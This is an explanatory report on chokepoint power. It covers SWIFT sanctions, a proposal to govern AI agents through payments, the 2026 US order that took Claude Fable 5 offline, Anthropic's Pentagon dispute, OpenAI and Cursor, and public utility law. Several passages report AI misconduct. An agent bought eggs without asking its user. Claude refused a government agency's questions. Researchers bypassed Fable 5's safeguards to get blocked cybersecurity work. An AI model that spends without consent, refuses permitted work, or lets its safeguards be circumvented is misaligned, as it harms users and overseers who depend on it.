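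SWIFT also began processing European messages separately, in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Cipriani and colleagues write that US surveillance can no longer reach this traffic. However, Farrell and Newman cite a 2017 European Commission review of an agreement to transfer EU payment messages to the United States. The United States probably now needs European cooperation to get data it once obtained by subpoena alone.

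### Cutting off Iran and Russia

By 2010 some 19 Iranian banks and 25 other institutions relied on SWIFT. In February 2012 a US Senate committee backed a measure that would allow sanctions on SWIFT itself if it kept serving Iranian institutions. The EU, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, banned SWIFT in March from serving the banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU or the United States would have managed this alone, because the EU was slow to agree on financial sanctions and the United States had limited authority over SWIFT, a Belgian company.

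Events in 2018 suggest that the United States can press SWIFT to disconnect banks without European support. SWIFT had reconnected Iranian banks in 2016 after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. When the United States left the agreement, it gave SWIFT six months to disconnect them again or face sanctions. European law did not require SWIFT to comply, and the EU opposed the move, but SWIFT complied. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, points out that governments can block either the messages or the correspondent banks that move the money. The most important correspondents are American, so few of the international banks that own SWIFT can risk a dispute with the US Treasury.

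The Russian case shows that states do not always use the power these conditions give them. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the European Parliament called for Russia to be excluded from SWIFT, but the resolution was not binding and SWIFT stayed neutral. The EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan could have ordered exclusions then, but they agreed to exclude selected banks only after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. SWIFT disconnected seven Russian and three Belarusian banks in March, then three more Russian banks and another Belarusian one in June.

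### Effects

*The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data* (Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2024) uses data on individual payments in TARGET2, the system that European banks then used for large euro transfers. It compares sanctioned Russian banks with other Russian banks before and after each measure.

| Measure | Payments received | Payments sent |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions of 2014 (limits on raising money in the EU) | −59% | −50% |
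| Sanctions of 2022, all types together | −92% | −92% |
| Exclusion from SWIFT, 2022 | −99.9% | −99.9% |

Payments had already fallen by about 99% between the announcement and the cut-off, so the banks' partners did not wait for the deadline. These figures may overstate the damage to Russia as a whole, since some business could have moved to unsanctioned Russian banks. The Bundesbank's research summary, *Lower TARGET2 payment flows due to EU sanctions against Russia* (2023), also notes that the research covers one payment system and does not examine evasion.

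The cost to a whole economy is harder to measure. *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (2026) examines Iran's loss of output from 2012, but the EU's oil embargo took effect in the same year as the SWIFT cut-off, so the total loss is of little use for estimating the effect of either measure. In *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (2026), Rios, Barba and Gianmoena used data from 129 countries and found higher prices after 2022 in the countries that imposed sanctions on Russia, but no robust evidence of lower GDP per person. These findings also reflect the combined effect of all the sanctions.

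Stopping payments is much easier than changing a government's policy. Iran wanted the SWIFT ban lifted as a priority in the nuclear talks, so the ban gave the other side something to offer. But Russia kept fighting in Ukraine after Russian banks lost access to SWIFT.

### Building alternatives

SWIFT's message formats are public, so other countries can copy them. Russia began developing its own network, SPFS, in 2014. SPFS carried about a fifth of Russia's domestic transfers in 2021, and by 2022 more than 400 banks had joined, most from Russia and other former Soviet republics. In 2015 China launched CIPS, which both carries messages and settles payments in renminbi. IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, traces CIPS to the Iranian ban, while Cipriani and colleagues emphasise China's wish to promote its currency. By January 2022 CIPS had 1,280 participants in 103 countries, but its volume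 was only about 0.3% of SWIFT's, and most of its transactions still used SWIFT messages.

France, Germany and Britain are close allies of the United States, but in 2019 they set up INSTEX to get around its sanctions on trade with Iran. INSTEX completed its first transaction, for medical equipment, in March 2020 and then saw little use. All these projects struggled for the same reason: a payment network is of little use to a bank until its trading partners join too.

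Most of those figures predate the 2022 cut-off, which gave Russia and its partners a much stronger reason to switch. In November 2025 Russia's finance minister said that 99.1% of trade with China was in roubles and yuan, according to a news summary in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). He had an interest in making the sanctions look ineffective, and we can't tell from a payment's currency which network carried the message. But if the figure is even roughly right, threatening to cut that trade off from the dollar would now achieve much less. IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, argues that such responses to sanctions are fragmenting the financial system.

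### Using payments to restrain AI agents

In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), Denton proposed that governments use the same kind of power over AI agents. Denton works in the Bank of England's payments operations and was writing on its staff blog, where staff give their own views. He suggests that authorities could register the accounts that agents control, limit what agents buy and how much they spend, flag unusual payments, and prepare powers to cut agents off in an emergency. People would keep their freedom to use their own money.

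Denton starts from the premise that agents need money to do much. An agent that can pay could hire people, advertise, or buy computing power to run copies of itself. He even claims that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale. This is too strong, because an agent inside a company's network could delete records or copy secrets without buying anything. Someone who wanted an agent to do harm could also pay for what it needed.

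The plan also assumes that payments pass through a few institutions that can see and block them. This is largely true of card networks and international transfers, but sanctions on banks also depend on knowing whose payment it is. Drott and colleagues could pick out Russian banks by two letters in each bank's identifying code. A payment that an agent makes with its owner's card has no such label. Denton mentions an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking the journalist who was using it. The card company would probably see this as ordinary shopping. Spending caps and emergency freezes can work only on accounts identified as an agent's. The plan therefore depends on registration, and people who intend to misuse an agent are the least likely to register it.

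Cryptocurrency is a harder case because its users can hold and send money without a bank. Denton argues that most of what an agent might buy is still sold for ordinary money, and that regulators can monitor the businesses that convert between the two. He also expects cryptocurrency to develop hubs of its own, such as large exchanges. That is plausible, since other networks have done so, but a hub gives a government power only if the government has authority over it and users cannot easily go elsewhere. The argument will also weaken if more sellers, especially of computing power, accept cryptocurrency directly. Denton limits his claim to present conditions, and a regulator would need to check regularly whether it still holds.

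Finally, Denton says that access is reversible, so authorities could relax the rules if fears about agents proved exaggerated. Iran's reconnection in 2016 shows that a government can lift a ban, but *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) reports that companies regularly keep restrictions in place after the sanctions behind them end. The cost of complying with rules against money laundering has also led banks to restrict services. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about 22% between 2011 and 2019, although the value of international payments grew. If banks were liable for what agents bought, many might refuse to serve even harmless agents.

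These controls would work best against ordinary mistakes. A company that lets an agent order office supplies could cap the agent's spending at $500 a day and know the most it could lose. The controls could also help restrain agents built on open-weight models, which no developer can switch off, although those agents would be especially hard to register. But monitoring an agent's payments would reveal a good deal about its owner. The US Treasury's first requests to SWIFT covered the payments of many people with no connection to terrorism, and formal limits came six years later. A law on agents' payments could set such limits from the start.

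### Whether hosted AI models are chokepoints

Governments could also try to use AI models themselves as they have used SWIFT. Hosted models clearly meet the condition about legal authority, because the US government can give orders to OpenAI or Anthropic without the European agreement it sought over SWIFT in 2012. It is less certain that they meet the condition about laws and agencies. Farrell and Newman found in 2019 that the United States lacked the means to make its internet companies cut off other countries, but the US order that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 shows that it can now stop at least one AI service.

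Hosted models do not fully meet the remaining condition, that users cannot easily avoid the hub. A customer that loses access to one model can buy a rival's or run an open-weight model. Switching may take months of testing, but a company can switch without its customers and suppliers switching too, whereas a bank that leaves SWIFT needs other banks to follow. In this respect AI models are more like oil, which Farrell and Newman cite as a market with too many suppliers for any single point of control.

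An order to every American developer at once would do more damage, because the main alternatives would be Chinese models and open-weight models people had already downloaded. Advanced chips are more like SWIFT than models are, since a buyer may have no other supplier.

A government with authority over the operator of a hosted model may be able to demand logs of what customers send, even if those customers could easily switch to another model. Being able to switch does not protect customers who do not know this is happening, and the SWIFT programme stayed secret for almost five years. The United States similarly used its position on the internet to collect large amounts of data from technology companies, while rarely trying to cut other countries off.

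## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That evening Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

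### From launch to return

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict filters against dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend software against attack.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before sending the models to "any destination worldwide" or giving any foreign person access. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*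 reports that the requirement applied until further notice, and that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Reports that it came back on 18 June are wrong. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) still described both models as offline on 24 June.

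Fable 5 came back with tighter restrictions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported way around its safeguards in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and these then go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised the government computing power for research, earlier access to future models that matter for national security, and staff to help test them. Although Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence, the company was still coordinating with the government on which other organisations could have it.

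### Why everyone lost access

US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

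Suppose an insurer in Chicago uses software that sends requests to Fable 5. Anthropic can see the insurer's account, but not the nationality of the clerk using the software. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered a Canadian clerk in the Chicago office. Anthropic could have asked its customers to check their staff's nationalities, but they could not have done so in 90 minutes. EU sanctions, by contrast, named the Russian banks that SWIFT had to disconnect, so SWIFT could keep serving other banks.

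Switching off both models was much easier than sorting their users, because the models were hosted and Anthropic had never released their weights. Customers who had bought access to Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also lost it, so buying from another seller did not protect them.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for the order novel and uncertain. Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter restricted foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision settles whether a company exports a model when the model answers someone's question.

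Access inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release. Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights probably receive the technology, but ordinary users of Fable 5 never see the weights.

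The department could reply that a model's abilities can be copied from its answers. In a technique called distillation, a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. In response, the Harvard essay points out that export rules on sharing with foreigners inside the country do not cover ordinary software in the form that computers run, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct some of its source code. Distillation may be easier than that, but it would be a better reason to limit bulk use than to ban every foreign programmer.

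Rozenshtein suggests that the order could also rest on the model's answers, since an answer containing information necessary for building a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. On that basis, the government could justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such answers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of US technology, which suggests that lawmakers doubted existing law covered such use.

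### The dispute over the risk

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity work that its filters should have blocked. David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said the weakness could make a cyberweapon usable. Rozenshtein reports Sacks as saying that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused.

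Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It later tested other models on the same tasks and found that at least eight, including older and smaller ones, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which an order to Anthropic could not affect. If these results are right, the recall of Fable 5 did very little to stop attackers from doing what Amazon had demonstrated. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it also says that government researchers examined its old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

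The government's better argument was about what the weakness might lead to. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Nobody had found a way to defeat all the safeguards, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. An official who learned that one safeguard had failed could reasonably worry about the rest.

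That worry could justify a short pause, but it doesn't explain why the government withheld written evidence from the company that had to make the repair. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, and some of them may have been researchers who could have helped. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to both models while it was evaluating them.

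Some observers suspected other motives. Rozenshtein notes that the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that the government reportedly did not plan similar controls on comparable models. There may also have been a security reason that Anthropic's tests did not address. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* relays a report that US officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

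Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging such weaknesses. Scores would depend on how much a weakness adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A government could announce in advance what score would lead to a recall. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models, so the government would need its own testers to do the scoring.

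### Regulation by private letter

Ten days before the order, President Trump told federal agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the agencies had until 1 August to design it, so Commerce acted while they were still designing the agreed alternative.

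Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). No other department had reviewed the letter, and he said the law did not require such a review. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the President's voluntary process. Developers may find it hard to treat that process as voluntary after such a warning. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request.

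Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked Lutnick for an explanation. Their letter, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), contains twelve questions about the order. They asked what tests the government had run, whether other models could do the same things, what would persuade the government to restore access, and who would decide. They also offered to discuss it in a classified meeting. The government could have explained its decision to them in private, even if it had good reason to keep a dangerous technique from the public.

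Before the Fable dispute, the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman described a similar way of governing in *Presidential Regulation*. They argue that US presidents increasingly regulate the economy directly, using powers over foreign affairs, national security and emergencies. Presidents can act faster than agencies because they can skip many procedures, and courts are more reluctant to overrule them. Meyer and Sitaraman call the result "less transparent, less accountable, and less stable" than legislation or ordinary regulation.

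*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies this criticism to the Fable order. The order is not a perfect example of presidential regulation, because a department issued it under an export law, and Meyer and Sitaraman distinguish presidential regulation from what agencies do. But the three complaints fit well, since the public learned the letter's wording from a leak, other departments had no say, and the government reversed itself within three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) likewise calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undermines international efforts to govern AI.

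Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the order, along with protection against political favouritism. But the reach of that power depends on how dangerous a model must be before the government can act. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Anthropic later gave lawmakers a draft bill with a threshold so high that critics doubted any government would ever use the power. After the draft leaked, the company promised to rewrite parts of it.

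### What customers lost

Most evidence of harm comes from individual customers. Legion, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had reason to describe its losses in strong terms because it was asking a court for help, and it had had access to Fable 5 for only three days.

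Every's *Fable, Disabled* (2026) graphs its writer's own use of AI tools. Before the shutdown, use was split about evenly between Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and afterwards it was almost entirely on Codex. The graph covers only one user, but it shows how quickly some people could switch. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout.

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had more to do. Greenberg Traurig warned that some software moves to a developer's newest model automatically, so a company might have depended on Fable 5 without choosing it. Before switching to another model, a company might also have to check its contracts, its data-handling rules and its tests of the replacement. Few customers could have become heavily dependent on Fable 5 by 12 June, but a similar order against a model that hospitals or banks had used for two years could do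 far more damage.

The payments company Ramp examined transactions by 70,000 US businesses and found that, after Fable 5 returned, the model's share of their spending on Anthropic levelled off at 11%. Channel 24's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів* attributes this mainly to price, since businesses were giving routine work to cheaper models. The plateau is therefore weak evidence that the shutdown drove customers away. Anthropic still sells the Fable line and has since released version 5.2.

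### Dependence on American models

The European Commission said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, and that the shutdown showed why Europe needed more technological independence. It had presented plans for this a week earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, which relays reporting by Politico. European politicians called for European frontier models. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister who is running for president, proposed a law to favour European technology, more government purchases from European companies, and priority access to low-carbon electricity for those companies. Much of the attention went to the French developer Mistral, which was reportedly seeking €3 billion from investors.

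The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports disagreement among European researchers about whether Europe should rely on its own models. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run capable models itself. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says Mistral has fallen far behind and Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity it would need. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot match models such as Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats. A contract alone would not have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic had to obey the US government, so Röttger's plan depends on the trade threats deterring Washington.

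The order also worked against a US policy of promoting American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the strategy behind this policy no longer mattered to decision-makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). In India, the head of the software-security company Indusface said the shutdown had ended the assumption that anyone who licensed the best technology could keep using it. *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) described the shutdown as an opening for Chinese developers.

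European businesses have been slower than politicians to change their approach. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that most still put performance and rapid adoption ahead of independence, and that the EU relies on foreign suppliers for over 80% of its key digital products and services. A company that uses a weaker European model gives up performance every day to protect itself against an order that may never come. A European model would also protect its users only from foreign governments. If its developer kept the weights, the French or German government might be able to switch it off just as quickly.

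## Refusing service: the Pentagon dispute, Cursor and public utility rules

The order against Fable 5 stopped a company from serving customers it wanted to keep. In two other disputes in 2026, the developer itself refused. Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for two purposes, and OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, a popular programming tool, after Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought it. Most businesses can turn customers away, and this rarely matters because the customers can go elsewhere. Rules limit when railways, telephone companies and power companies can do so, because their customers often have nowhere else to go. Some scholars and politicians want similar rules for AI companies.

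### Anthropic's two limits

The US military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In a later dispute over how the military could use them, the Pentagon wanted to allow "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person making the decision. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports, but it would not accept the limits in a contract.

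On 27 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly told his department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government can use to exclude a company whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which Anthropic said was hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger.

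Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts on 9 March. The law at issue in San Francisco covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, at issue in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), covers such a risk from "any person".

| Date in 2026 | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
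| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the designation | |
| 8 April | | Three judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules the designation unlawful | |
| 25 September | | The same three judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In April the Washington judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Anthropic had given evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

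Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that she noted the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

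The Washington majority decided that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the evidence the majority relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required hostile intent. The majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no such intent, so the two courts disagree less about the facts than their opposite results suggest.

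The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery, and Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the majority held that the way Anthropic trained the model could still constrain military operations. This reasoning could apply to other customers that run a model on their own machines, because they control whether it runs, but the developer's decisions about how it behaves are already in the weights.

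The majority also excused the Pentagon for skipping steps that the law requires before an exclusion, because it thought skipping them had made no difference. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* calls this a finding of "harmless error". The finding is troubling because a supplier that can respond before it is excluded may be able to propose a less drastic solution.

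Both rulings remain in force. After the September ruling, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported that Lin had made her injunction permanent and that nothing further had happened in that case. The Washington designation still lets the Pentagon order contractors to remove Claude from their work for it. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, arguing that it raised no legal questions of broad significance. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to a rehearing. He notes that the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

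### Who should decide on lawful uses

AFPI, a think tank aligned with President Trump, makes the government's case well. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But it argues that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because voters can hold a president, but not a chief executive, to account for a war.

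This argument is strongest when the military has no substitute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said in May that the department had depended on a single AI vendor and would never do so again. Putting a new model into classified systems takes much longer than opening an account with another company, so a refusal by the only supplier could delay an operation, while it would have been an inconvenience if the department had three.

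Anthropic's side starts from a seller's ordinary freedom to set terms. Notice & Comment, a legal blog, points out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through normal purchasing procedures. In TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), four industry groups argue that the government may not use national security as a pretext in a disagreement over contract terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, although their employers could gain from Anthropic's exclusion. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic says the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026).

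Requiring that uses be "lawful" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Suppose a law lets an agency buy records of people's movements, but the agency has only enough staff to study a few hundred people. With AI, it could study everyone. Legislators may not have forbidden this because nobody could do it when they wrote the law.

The democratic argument gives the government good reason to buy a different model or ask Congress for a law on military AI, but it doesn't justify treating a disagreement over terms as a security threat. The Pentagon has a legitimate worry about contractors, because a targeting system built by another company could fail if the Claude model inside it refused a request. The Pentagon could address this by excluding Claude from systems used in combat while leaving contractors free to use it for drafting reports.

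### OpenAI and Cursor

Programmers use Cursor to write software with AI models from several developers. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in mid-August 2026 for $60 billion. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI sells its own programming tool, Codex.

On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed doing so on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI added that as its models became more capable, it was more accountable for how customers used them. It would not give Cursor any future models, including Astra, which it was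 about to release.

OpenAI's contract let it cancel only within a limited time after Cursor changed owners, so it might have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved. It also gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, whereas Anthropic's customers had lost Fable 5 within hours. But OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking any terms, and said it had enormous respect for the team after nearly four years of working together.

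Cursor could probably have coped with losing OpenAI's models. According to *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition* (Hart, 2026), Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of its AI traffic at 5%. Truell had reason to play down the loss, and a share of traffic does not show how many programmers would have missed the models. But Cursor already offered alternatives, so its customers were much less dependent on OpenAI than the Pentagon had been on Anthropic.

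The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November and on 2 December announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that Cursor, now called Grok Build, will get the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The deal has stronger protections covering the use of OpenAI's models and their output, but the companies have not published the details. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses about why OpenAI changed its mind, including that it wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public.

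Whatever the reason, OpenAI's power to refuse service probably helped it get better terms. Programmers who relied on its models in Cursor spent three months not knowing whether they would lose access.

### Five tools from public utility law

In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, published three months before the Cursor dispute, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) raise concerns about developers that compete with their own customers. Their remedy comes from public utility law, which American lawmakers developed for services such as railways, electricity and telephones. It includes five main tools.

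Common carriage is a legal duty to serve everyone on equal terms. Before regulation, American railways charged different customers different prices, and Standard Oil secretly got lower rates, as Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* recounts. A competitor with equally good oil could lose its business because it paid more for freight. Common carriers may still refuse service for good reasons, for example if a customer will not pay or wants to ship leaking chemicals.

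Price rules limit what a monopoly can charge. Regulators traditionally let a utility recover its costs and earn a fair return on what it has invested. Leaving out taxes, a simple version for an AI model would be

$$R = O + \frac{C}{T} + rC$$

where *R* is the revenue the developer may collect in a year, *O* is the cost of running the model, *C* is the cost of training it, *T* is the number of years it will be in use and *r* is the permitted rate of return. Suppose the model cost $1.2 billion to train and $600 million a year to run, will last three years and may earn 10%. The developer could collect $1.12 billion in the first year. If customers sent ten billion requests, the average price would be 11.2 cents.

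Separation rules stop a company from owning businesses at different layers of the supply chain. American law has long kept banks out of most other kinds of business, and after the 1929 crash Congress also separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, has proposed a similar split between AI infrastructure and AI systems. According to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, she said on 1 December that Amazon, which is headquartered in her district, would have to choose between its cloud business and its AI systems. The split might also be useful for SpaceX, which makes the Grok models and sells computing power to Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, and SpaceX could hurt it by raising the price.

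Under entry licensing, a company must get permission before it opens, as banks must. Jayapal's plan includes federal charters and safety testing. A licence lets the government set conditions before anyone depends on the service, but the cost of getting one can keep out new competitors.

Finally, the state can provide the service itself. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) argue that the US government should own and run some cloud infrastructure, data and model development while it regulates private companies. Governments are already trying versions of this, and Sitaraman's *Public Options* compares nine programmes, which range from paying companies to do the work to public ownership. With a public model, the Pentagon would not have needed Anthropic's consent. But citizens would have depended on courts and legislators to prevent abuse, because no outside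 company would have been in a position to object.

### Which layers of AI resemble utilities

Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, argues that lawmakers should ask which layers of AI need regulation and which tools suit each one. He stresses that utility regulation never followed a single blueprint for every industry. Utilities do tend to have similar features. Other businesses use them as inputs, they usually provide services instead of goods, and something limits competition, such as the cost of building a second network or the difficulty of switching.

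Cloud computing fits this description well, because many businesses need it and a data centre is expensive to build and hard to move out of. Hosted models fit less neatly, because several companies compete and some customers can switch in an afternoon. Chips fit worse than their extreme market concentration would suggest, because buyers can resell them and, unlike a hosted model's future answers, stockpile them.

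The most detailed proposals concern the cloud. Ramzanali's plan, summarised in Vanderbilt University's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, combines separation with neutrality (equal treatment of customers) and interoperability (common technical standards that make it easier to switch clouds). It would also designate the cloud as critical infrastructure. For models, Ramzanali and Wheeler would forbid developers to unjustly discriminate against competing applications in price, speed or quality. For chips, LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* recommends that public investment not entrench only the existing producers.

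Much of this thinking comes from Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which found concentration both within layers and across them. Competition among model developers has been stronger than many people expected in 2023, so utility rules are now easier to justify for the cloud than for models.

### What a duty to serve would have changed

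The effect on the two disputes would depend on how lawmakers worded the duty.

| Version of the duty | Anthropic and the Pentagon | OpenAI and Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Offer all customers the same terms | Anthropic could keep its two limits if they applied to everyone | OpenAI would have to keep serving Cursor unless it had a good reason to stop |
| Allow every lawful use | Anthropic would have to drop both limits | OpenAI might also lose some of its restrictions on how customers use the output |
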